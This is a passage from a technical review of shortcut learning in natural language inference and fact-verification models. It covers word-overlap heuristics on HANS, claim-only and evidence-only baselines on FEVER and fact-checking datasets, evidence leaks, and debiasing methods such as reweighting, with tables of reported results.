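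They trained four models on the inference dataset MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. In the HANS columns, the first number is accuracy where the heuristic gives the right answer, and the second is accuracy where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
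| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical parse) | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

A model that found these sentences too hard and guessed would score around 50% in every cell. Scores near zero mean that the model kept giving the answer the heuristic predicts. BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap overall, but its accuracy varied widely by construction. It got 39% right on one construction with "and" and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

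Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76% accuracy even after the researchers excluded those who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they probably weren't following the heuristics.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when only the premise contains a negation.

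Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT to 100% on all three heuristics, but it did worse on constructions that the researchers left out of the added data. BERT originally got every entailed passive right, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". After training on the other constructions, including passives without entailment, it got none of them right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. It did better on adverbs left out of the added data, scoring 84% on non-entailed cases such as "probably" and 96% on entailed ones such as "certainly".

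A good score on a challenge set is weak evidence if the model trained on similar examples. Reading comprehension had few challenge sets. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) listed the lack of public ones as one of their two main concerns.

### The HEUR score, model size and longer training

Bandel and colleagues summarise reliance on a heuristic in one number:

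$$\text{HEUR}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{consistent}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

An example is consistent if the heuristic gives the right answer for it, and inconsistent if it gives the wrong one. HEUR is a model's accuracy on consistent examples minus its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so lower is better. A model that gets 88% of consistent examples and 61% of inconsistent ones right has a HEUR of 27 points.

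All the test examples have high overlap, defined as the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number in the shorter text. This measure doesn't penalise a long passage for its extra words. If we count only content words, passage A about the Lindal bridge would score 5/5, or 1, compared with its Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

The table gives median results on the lexical overlap part of HANS for models trained on MNLI. Each cell shows consistent accuracy, inconsistent accuracy and, in bold, HEUR.

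| Model | After one pass through the training data | After six passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 97.3 / 3.6 / **93.7** | 62.0 / 43.5 / **18.5** |
| BERT-large | 91.1 / 27.6 / **63.5** | 82.6 / 68.0 / **14.6** |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 / 9.7 / **89.7** | 98.0 / 76.8 / **21.2** |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 / 81.4 / **18.4** | 99.6 / 92.4 / **4.2** |

Model size and training both helped greatly, though ordinary validation accuracy stayed between 84% and 89%. RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS. Joshi and colleagues reported only 56% for the same model on HANS pairs without entailment, possibly because they used a different selection of pairs or a different training run.

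A weakness of HEUR is that a model can lower it by getting worse at the consistent examples. This partly explains the 75-point drop in the BERT-base row. The model's average accuracy over both groups rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, and random guessing would get 50% with a HEUR of zero. Anyone using HEUR should therefore report both accuracies with it.

The effects were also weaker on other tasks. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two questions that share nearly all their words mean the same thing, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six passes, RoBERTa-large had a slightly higher HEUR than RoBERTa-base (70.9 against 68.2), and the best model in the study got only 42% of the inconsistent pairs right. ALSQA contains 365 reading-comprehension questions reworded to share more words with the passage. On these, a larger ELECTRA model had about half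 the HEUR of a smaller one (18.1 against 37.1), but longer training made almost no difference.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, including those that contradict a heuristic. As indirect evidence, they compared how well large and small models predicted words in unseen sentences before being trained on a task. The larger models were 4% to 8% better on ordinary sentences and 15% to 33% better on unlikely ones.

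### Why models learn these rules

If larger models can learn the intended rule from the same data, why don't smaller ones? Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* by making two versions of SQuAD questions, an easy one that a shortcut solves and a hard one that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

In their word-overlap set, the easy passage contains a sentence that shares more than 75% of the question's content words, along with a paraphrase of it that shares at most 25%. The hard passage contains only the paraphrase. A second set tests whether a model just looks for the right type of answer. For "When did Luther graduate?", the easy passage has only one date, 1506, when he received his master's degree. The hard passage also gives 1501, when he entered university. The figures below come from this second set, but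 the word-overlap set showed similar trends.

BiDAF, a 2017 reading-comprehension model, scored 69 F1 on hard questions after training only on hard ones, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. BERT learned easy questions faster, reaching 90 F1 on them after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for hard ones. It also needed fewer units for easy questions. With most units in its last layer blocked, 96 were enough to reach 91 F1 on easy questions, compared with 384 on hard ones. Blocking units is only a rough substitute for testing smaller models.

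Lai and colleagues attribute these results to training, in which each step adjusts the model in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Early on, the model learns the shortcut because it quickly corrects many answers. Once the model can answer the easy questions, training on the few remaining errors does little to teach it anything more difficult. When 90% of the questions were easy, BiDAF's score on hard ones barely changed for 800 steps after the first 300. When 10% were easy, the gap between its scores on easy and hard questions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24.

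This seems to conflict with the finding that longer training helps, since examples that contradict the overlap heuristic make up less than 0.1% of MNLI. The type of model may explain the difference. BERT-base, the better of the two models that Lai and colleagues tested, was still near chance on HANS after six passes. RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining, got most of HANS right. More pretraining may give a model enough knowledge of language to learn from a few counterexamples.

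### Overlap in current models

The older results still apply to small models trained on a single dataset, which some fact-checkers use as re-rankers or verifiers. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on HANS pairs with high overlap and no entailment, similar to its results seven years earlier. A new method for finding and countering shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point, but results varied a lot between training runs.

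RoBERTa-large already avoided earlier models' near-total failure on HANS, so there's little reason to expect it in a modern LLM. Some weakness probably remains after training on a small dataset. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes a training method that improved the HANS results of LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MNLI. The gains were mostly on non-entailment examples, so ordinary training must have left errors there.

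The best current models' scores on HANS and PAWS are not established. A high score would be hard to interpret because both sets have been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data. Older surveys are not much help. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), for example, covers shortcuts in LLMs, but much of its evidence comes from BERT and similar models.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes words from NLI examples and measures how much of a model's above-chance performance survives. It uses 368 newly written items to avoid leaked test data, and all eight LLMs kept more of this performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without the usual cues. When nouns were removed from the older benchmarks, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of it on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool models. This is good evidence that LLMs still use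 cues in familiar test formats, but weaker evidence about overlap, which the paper leaves open as a possible explanation for some results. It is also unclear whether reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, share the weakness.

New datasets can still reward word overlap. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that uses only overlap, labeling pairs with the most overlap entailment, those in the middle contradiction and those with the least neutral. The rule reached an F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data, 54% on the normal version and 40% on a hard version. With three equally common labels, guessing would get about 33%. Overlap could therefore help an LLM do fairly well on the normal version.

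*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tended to do worse on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. However, it measured overlap by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and longer sentences usually need more edits. Accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, so length might explain part of the pattern.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence, which concerns the vectors that models compute from text. Even embedding models trained to judge similarity of meaning struggle when two texts share most of their words but differ in one attribute or relation. Instruction tuning, which trains an LLM to follow requests, improved the vectors in other respects but did not necessarily fix this. The failures were worst in the middle layers, so they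 don't translate directly into wrong answers from the LLM. A dense retriever is more vulnerable because it ranks passages by comparing such vectors.

Irrelevant text still distracts models, as it did in 2017. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate, and wrote longer chains of reasoning, as distractors became more similar to the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 and Gemma3. More similar distractors lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task. The number of distractors affected larger Qwen3 models less. Increasing it from one to 50 on the mathematics task lowered accuracy by 16.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

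Neither result isolates the effect of shared words. *Lost in the Noise* measures similarity with embeddings, which reflect both meaning and wording, so a distractor may score as similar because it is closer to the topic. A direct test would compare distractors with the same content, some using the question's words and others using synonyms.

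## Cues in the claim alone or the evidence alone

Unlike word overlap, some cues lie in just one of the two texts, so a model can use them without comparing anything. Partial-input baselines, which Kaushik and Lipton used on reading comprehension, are the standard way to find them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the method into four steps:

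1. Choose the part of the input to keep, such as the claim.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test that model on the reduced test set.

The score to beat is that of a program that always gives the most common label.

The method became popular in 2018 through two papers on natural language inference that removed the premise, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by Gururangan and colleagues and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak and colleagues. In SNLI, one of the datasets they examined, crowdworkers had read an image caption and written hypotheses to fit each label, and they often used words such as "cat" and "sleeping" in contradictions. Sleeping contradicts almost any caption about people doing something, so it was an easy choice for workers who needed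 a false sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports that Poliak's group also found that workers used "instrument" and "touching" more in entailments.

Feng and colleagues give the accuracy of Gururangan's hypothesis-only model on SNLI as 67.0%. Their own hypothesis-only model, which used BERT, reached 70.1%, compared with 88.3% for BERT with both sentences. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

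### A verdict from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. They tested it on FEVER's development set, where the three verdicts are equally common.

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same verdict | none | 33.3% |
| Decomposable Attention | claim and evidence | 52.1% |
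| InferSent, random word vectors | claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN | claim and evidence | 69.7% |

The claim-only BERT scored 61.7%, within eight points of NSMN, the leading system in the first FEVER competition. That gap probably understates how much the evidence contributed, because BERT was the stronger language model. A claim-only version of NSMN might have scored well below 61.7%.

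To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase w and a label l,

$$\text{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here p(w,l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in a claim with label l. The fraction compares how common the label is among occurrences of w with how common it is overall. Suppose a phrase in refuted claims makes up 0.002 of all occurrences, 80% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, and the overall share of "refutes" is 33%. With natural logarithms,

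$$\text{LMI}=0.002\times\ln\frac{0.8}{0.33}=0.002\times 0.886=0.00177$$

A rare phrase that appears only in refuted claims, with a joint share of 0.00001, scores 0.000011, about 160 times less. Ranking by p(l|w) alone would put the rare phrase first, even though it seldom occurs in the training data. LMI gives higher scores to cues that are common enough for a model to learn and to affect many verdicts.

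These are five of the ten two-word phrases that ranked highest for "refutes":

| Phrase | LMI, training set | Share refuted, training set | Share refuted, development set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| did not | 0.00148 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 0.00072 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 0.00064 | 87% | 97% |
| only ever | 0.00053 | 86% | 82% |
| to be | 0.00044 | 50% | 65% |

Most of the ten express negation or failure. FEVER's interface discouraged writers from using "not", and many of them seem to have found substitutes such as "yet to" and "refused to". "To be" is on the list because its 50% is more than twice the usual rate. Only about 20% of training claims are refuted, according to the class counts in the appendix to *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. A third of claims in the development set are refuted, which partly explains the higher shares there.

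Supported claims have cues too. In the training set, 72% of occurrences of "at least" and 90% of "person who" are in supported claims, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. The cues for NEI are weaker, and several are names, such as "Will Ferrell", that don't predict NEI in the development set.

A claim-only model could also succeed by using facts learned in pretraining, and BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on the claims twice, once starting with GloVe word vectors, which reflect how people use words across a large collection of text, and once with random vectors. The random version could learn only from FEVER's training claims, yet it beat the majority baseline by 21 points. GloVe added only 3.2 points, and some of that gain may come from treating synonyms alike rather than from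 knowledge of the world.

So most of InferSent's claim-only score doesn't depend on outside knowledge. The experiment can't show whether the same is true of BERT, which scored 4.4 points higher and had far more opportunity to learn facts.

### The symmetric test set

To remove the cues from the test, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair. The new pair has the same verdict as the original but states the opposite facts, and crossing the two pairs gives two more with the opposite verdict. One original claim was that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life:

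| Claim | Evidence: he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles | Evidence: he was born in Havana and never left the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He stayed in Cuba his whole life | refutes (original pair) | supports |
| He moved from Cuba to California at 15 | supports | refutes |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each verdict, as in the table of Lindal bridge pairs, so no phrase in either text alone predicts the verdict. Cues that depend on both texts, such as word overlap, can still predict it.

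The set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that NSMN had classified correctly. It leaves out the NEI (not enough info) class, whose passages have to be selected, which can introduce other cues. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time. A few labels are still debatable. For example, membership of a Los Angeles gang doesn't establish that Williams moved to California at 15.

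NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the supported and refuted claims in the development set to 58.7% on the new test. The 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts may be the wrong baseline for the new test, because the results column is headed "generated", which suggests that it covers only the 717 pairs outside the original 239. If a verifier ignores the evidence and gets an original pair right, it must get the same claim wrong with the new evidence, and it can get the new claim right with only one of the two pieces of evidence. It would therefore get at most one of the three generated pairs right. NSMN's 58.7% would then mean that it relied heavily on the claim but often changed its verdict with the evidence.

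### Reweighting and ensemble debiasing

A symmetric training set would have been too expensive to write, so Schuster and colleagues changed how much each existing example counts. Example i gets an extra weight $\alpha_i\geq 0$. The bias of phrase j towards label c is then the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have the label:

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,I[y_i=c]}{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

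where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If a phrase appears in eight refuted claims and two supported ones, its bias towards "refutes" is 0.8. Giving each supported claim an extra weight of 3 makes it count as four claims, so the two sides balance at eight each and the bias falls to 0.5.

Because a claim contains many phrases, the method has to find the example weights $\alpha_i$ jointly. It minimizes the sum of each phrase's largest bias across the labels, with a penalty on large weights. It computes the weights before training and then multiplies each example's training error by $1+\alpha_i$, so it works with any model. In the reweighted data, claims containing "did not" have the label "refutes" 35% of the time, down from 83%.

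| Model | Training | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | ordinary | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| ESIM | reweighted | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | ordinary | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| BERT | reweighted | 84.6% | 61.6% |

Each model gained only about three points on the generated pairs. On ordinary FEVER claims, ESIM lost 4.8 points and BERT lost 1.6, at least partly because the cues still work there. Since the phrase statistics were almost flat after reweighting, the remaining errors must have other causes, such as combinations of words that the method doesn't balance or poor handling of the evidence's meaning.

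Ensemble debiasing works on the same principle but uses a second model instead of a list of phrases. Researchers first train a limited model, such as a claim-only classifier. They then multiply its probabilities by the full model's, rescale the results to add up to one, and train the full model on this combined prediction. After training, they discard the limited model. For example, with two possible verdicts, the claim-only model might give "refutes" a probability of 0.9 while the full model gives each verdict 0.5. The combined probability of "refutes" is then 0.9. If the correct verdict is "refutes", the training error is small (0.11, as a negative logarithm) and the full model learns little. If it is "supports", the error is 2.30, so the full model learns most from claims whose cues are misleading. The method can only counter cues that the limited model has learned.

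### A verdict from the evidence alone

In *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021), Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima removed the claim instead. They used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, two fact-checking sites. The evidence for each claim was the text of the first ten Google results for it, excluding the site that had checked it. They trained a random forest on word counts, an LSTM (an older neural network for text) and BERT, each with the claim, the evidence or both. These are BERT's macro-F1 scores:

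| Trained on | Tested on | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes | Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| PolitiFact | Snopes | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.259 |
| Snopes | PolitiFact | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.191 |

Evidence alone was best in every row, but the difference was large only in the first. Of the eight best results across all three models and two versions of F1, five came from evidence alone, two from the claim alone and one from both together.

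Hansen and colleagues conclude that such models aren't learning to reason about claim and evidence. They note that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same evidence, so a model without the claim can't get both right. This is a convincing criticism of the dataset, but the conclusion about models needs some qualification. Google returned the snippets because they matched the claim, so they probably repeat much of it, and a model given only the evidence would still see those parts. BERT also scored lower on PolitiFact with both texts than with the evidence alone, which suggests a problem with training, since it could have equalled the evidence-only score by learning to ignore the claim. When the researchers removed snippets one by one, BERT's score with both inputs barely changed, so it had apparently learned to rely on the claim. The scores of the random forest and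 the LSTM fell much more.

The snippets can give away the verdict because many of them come from other fact-checks or repeat their conclusions, as Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) found in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. For a claim about a woman whom Google Earth had supposedly found on a desert island, one snippet from the site Truth or Fiction called the story a hoax. Removing the original fact-checker's site doesn't prevent this if another organisation has checked the same claim.

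They used typical web addresses and phrases to search for such leaks in MultiFC, the dataset from which both sets of claims came. The search flagged 69.7% of the false or misleading claims. A manual check found at least one real leak for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. These figures imply that roughly 77% of the false or misleading claims have a leak.

Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT on the same data splits as Hansen's group and scored it separately on claims with and without detected leaks. The table gives micro-F1, which here equals accuracy.

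| Test claims | Input | Leak detected | No leak detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | evidence only | 59.2% | 23.0% |
| PolitiFact | claim and evidence | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Snopes | evidence only | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Snopes | claim and evidence | 68.7% | 57.2% |

PolitiFact has six labels, and the most common one covers about 20% of claims. On claims without detected leaks, BERT therefore did only slightly better than always predicting that label. The Snopes figures are harder to interpret because 64% of those claims are false, and the share is even higher among claims with leaks. Claims with and without detected leaks also differ in other ways, but Glockner and colleagues confirmed the effect by comparing the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence.

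A model that relies on a leaked verdict can still be reading the evidence correctly, because a passage that calls the story a hoax does refute the claim. But no such passage exists yet for a new claim, so the benchmark score doesn't show how well the model would do on one. Leaks are also hard to replace with better evidence. Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims and found that only 20 refutations used evidence that contradicted the claim directly. Most of the others depended on tracing where the claim came from. One post claimed that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, and nobody had published a denial before the fact-check. The checkers refuted it by showing that it rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. To prevent leaks, AVeriTeC requires evidence to be older than the claim, but this doesn't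 help when nobody had written evidence against the claim by then.

### From a cue in the data to a fault in the system

A high claim-only score does not show that the full system ignores its evidence, because the claim-only classifier is a different model that had only the cues to learn from. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data and models, comes close to making this mistake when it treats above-chance partial-input scores as a sign that models learn to exploit the cues.

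Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model on partial input to teaching a person from examples with the relevant context removed. The person would have to rely on give-away words, but might learn the task properly from complete examples. To test whether RoBERTa uses context, they selected SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-count model had classified correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same, so a model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the edited premise, in which she sits on an ox in the Sahara.

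| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

These are RoBERTa's accuracies on 300 edited pairs, 50 for each change. The average is 73%, while the word-count model scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%, but accuracy was 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. Even so, a model trained on data full of cues had learned to use the premise in most cases. It also got about 75% right on a second set of 300 edits, from a related task. In some errors it stayed confident in the old label, so the cues may still have outweighed the premise there.

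Results for RoBERTa-base on image captions are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Elazar and colleagues tested more models on ten datasets by replacing one part of the input with the same part of another example, chosen at random. A fact-checking version would keep the claim and substitute a passage about something else, so that the correct verdict becomes NEI. Their score is the share of "supports" and "refutes" verdicts (or the equivalent labels) that change. They found that reliance on one part of the input depends mainly on the dataset, and that models don't always use the cues a dataset contains. GPT-3's verdicts changed less often as the prompt included more worked examples, although its accuracy went up. A model that only checked for shared words could also pass this test, because it would detect that a random passage was unrelated to the claim.

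A stricter test changes only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue to another place in the agent's record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer comes from the cue.

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, as the SQuAD results showed. As an extreme example, Feng and colleagues construct an artificial version of SNLI by adding one code letter to each premise and one to each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral, with similar combinations for other letters. Neither letter alone predicts the label, so both partial-input baselines miss the pattern. But a model that sees both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either.

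They also found such patterns in the real data. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera", BERT correctly predicted "contradiction". In the training data, children near a camera are usually smiling.

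### Claim-only scores in 2026

Usmanova and colleagues updated the claim-only baseline on four fact-checking datasets. In the table below, the claim-only model is a logistic regression on word counts, a method far older than BERT. The first three score columns show macro-F1. The last two show the change in accuracy when two Llama 3.1 models received retrieved passages along with the claim, with the same prompt.

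| Dataset | Random verdicts | Claim-only word counts | Best system with evidence | Llama 8B, effect of evidence | Llama 70B, effect of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 48.2 | +21.6 | +6.8 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 70.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 32.0 | −24.4 | −19.4 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | +3.9 | +20.1 |

The claim-only model beat random verdicts by 6.5 points on SciFact, whose expert writers had avoided obvious negations. It beat them by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts with scientific abstracts. No system that used retrieved evidence did better than random on ClimateCheck.

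Usmanova and colleagues attribute the drop on ClimateCheck to poor retrieval. The Llama models received passages from BM25, which placed only 6% of the gold abstracts among its first five results. They report that LLMs give too many NEI verdicts on datasets like this one, but NEI is the correct answer for an irrelevant abstract, so part of the drop may not come from verifier errors. Still, a model's accuracy changes by 24 points when it receives evidence, so the evidence does affect its verdicts.

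Retrieval doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. The two Llama models scored 14 and 15 points higher with gold abstracts than with retrieved ones. Adding those gains to their BM25 scores gives roughly 42% and 50%, still below the 53% and 54% they reached without evidence. They may have had trouble relating informal posts to formal abstracts even when given the right one.

An appendix repeats the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, on small samples:

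| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by word matching | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With Opus 4.8, retrieved evidence lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC too, where it had helped the Llama models. Allowing Opus 4.8 a second search raised its AVeriTeC score to 47.6%, still far below its score with no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues emphasise the 49-point gap between retrieved and gold evidence, which they see as proof that retrieval is the bottleneck. The gap between gold evidence and no evidence is at least as important. It amounts to only four claims on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, so these samples hardly test whether Opus 4.8 can judge a claim from evidence.

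Wrong gold labels add some uncertainty. Usmanova and colleagues had two LLMs, one of them Opus 4.8, examine 40 errors. Both models classed 38% of these as annotation mistakes or debatable cases, although their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about five points as possible noise. The 0.3-point changes on SciFact fall within that range, but the drops on ClimateCheck are larger. A sample of 40 errors can't establish how many labels are wrong overall, and two LLMs from the same company may make the same mistakes.

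### Cues and prior knowledge

A claim-only score doesn't show where the model's information came from, and Usmanova and colleagues don't separate the possible sources. The word-count model had no pretraining, so it could use only what the training claims contained, which includes annotators' habits but also real differences in how people phrase true and false claims. Close variants of test claims in the training data may also have helped, since ClimateCheck posts often express the same scientific point in different words and the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

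By contrast, nobody trained Opus 4.8 on these labels for the experiment. Its 81% on AVeriTeC probably comes in large part from its knowledge of the events. Fact-checkers had published verdicts on all of these claims, and the model's training data may include some of those verdicts. That would be a leak like the ones Glockner and colleagues found, but filtering the search results would not remove it, because the verdict would be stored in the model rather than in a retrieved passage.

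Scores on the symmetric test set don't distinguish reliance on cues from reliance on knowledge either. Many of its generated evidence passages contradict real-world facts, such as one in which Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. A model that answered from correct knowledge would give each claim the same verdict whatever the evidence, and so would a model that relied on the phrase "did not" in the claim. Both would be right on half of the full set. A low score shows only that the evidence had too little influence on the verdicts.

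Testing a model on claims for which the two sources give different answers can show which source it uses. The table shows the verdicts of two imaginary claim-only models. One answers "refutes" to any claim with a negation and "supports" to the rest, and the other uses a stored fact, the capital of Brazil.

| Claim | Negation rule | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brasília is the capital of Brazil. | supports | supports |
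| Brasília is not the capital of Brazil. | refutes | refutes |
| Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil. | supports | refutes |
| Rio de Janeiro is not the capital of Brazil. | refutes | supports |

Only the last two rows distinguish the models. Most FEVER claims containing "did not" are false, so a typical negated claim is like the second row, and a model could answer it correctly from either source. Invented claims, such as those about the Lindal bridge, avoid this problem.

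The distinction also affects the remedy, because reweighting can weaken the link between "failed to" and "refutes" but isn't designed to update facts that a model learned in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues give the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. If the evidence is her Wikipedia page from before the final, the correct verdict is "supports", and a model that relied on "failed to" would wrongly answer "refutes". If the evidence is the page from after the final, the same model would be right by luck, while a model that relied on facts learned in 2018 would be wrong.

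## Word overlap mistaken for support

A passage can share a claim's words, be about its subject, or establish whether it is true. The three usually occur together, because a passage that settles a claim about a bridge normally names the bridge. But a passage can do some of these without the others, as does passage D, a fourth invented passage about Lindal: "After the 2019 inspection, Lindal closed its swimming pool."

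| Passage | Word overlap with the claim | About the bridge? | Settles the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the bridge "never closed") | 0.56 | yes | yes, refutes it |
| B (the council "shut the Lindal crossing") | 0.18 | yes | yes, supports it |
| C (the bridge "was due for an inspection") | 0.67 | yes | no |
| D (the swimming pool) | 0.57 | no | no |

A verifier that answers "supports" when the overlap is above 0.5 and NEI otherwise gets all four wrong. A stricter rule that required all five of the claim's content words would correctly return NEI for C, which has no word for closing. It would still accept A, which contains all five words but also "never". A verifier that checked only the subject would reject D but couldn't tell A, B and C apart.

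Errors like the one on C are a particular risk in retrieval-based systems, because retrievers tend to rank passages higher when they share words with the claim, and return their best matches even when nothing in the collection supports or refutes the claim.

### Removing the part that settles the claim

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues produced passages like C by cutting information out of good evidence. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the datasets FEVER, VitaminC (described below) and HoVer, whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles. They then selected claims that all three models had classified correctly with the gold evidence. A program deleted either a whole sentence of that evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause. It never replaced words, because a new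 word could change the verdict by itself.

They drew 3,000 shortened passages from the results, 1,000 for each of three outcomes: all the models still classified the evidence as sufficient, all classified it as insufficient, or they disagreed. Annotators then judged, without using outside knowledge, whether the remaining text was sufficient. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

| Models' judgement of the shortened passage | Passages | Insufficient according to annotators |
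| --- | --- | --- |
| All three: sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| Models disagree | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three: insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

When all three models judged the evidence insufficient, they were nearly always right, but when all three judged it sufficient, they were wrong 43% of the time. The sample contains equal numbers of each outcome, regardless of how often each occurred, so 43% is not the error rate for deletions in general. The models missed deleted sentences more often than deleted phrases. Among the passages that all three accepted, annotators found 275 of 400 insufficient after a sentence was deleted and 155 of 600 after a phrase was deleted. Among deleted phrases, the models detected 63% of the important dates but only 21% of the adverbs.

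Overlap could explain some of these errors, since a shortened passage keeps most of the words it shared with the claim. One claim was that Celine Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records. The remaining evidence gave only the date on which the album "was originally released", yet BERT answered "supports". FEVER's training data encourages reliance on overlap because evidence contains, on average, 69% of the claim's words when it supports the claim, 59% when it refutes it and 54% when the label is NEI.

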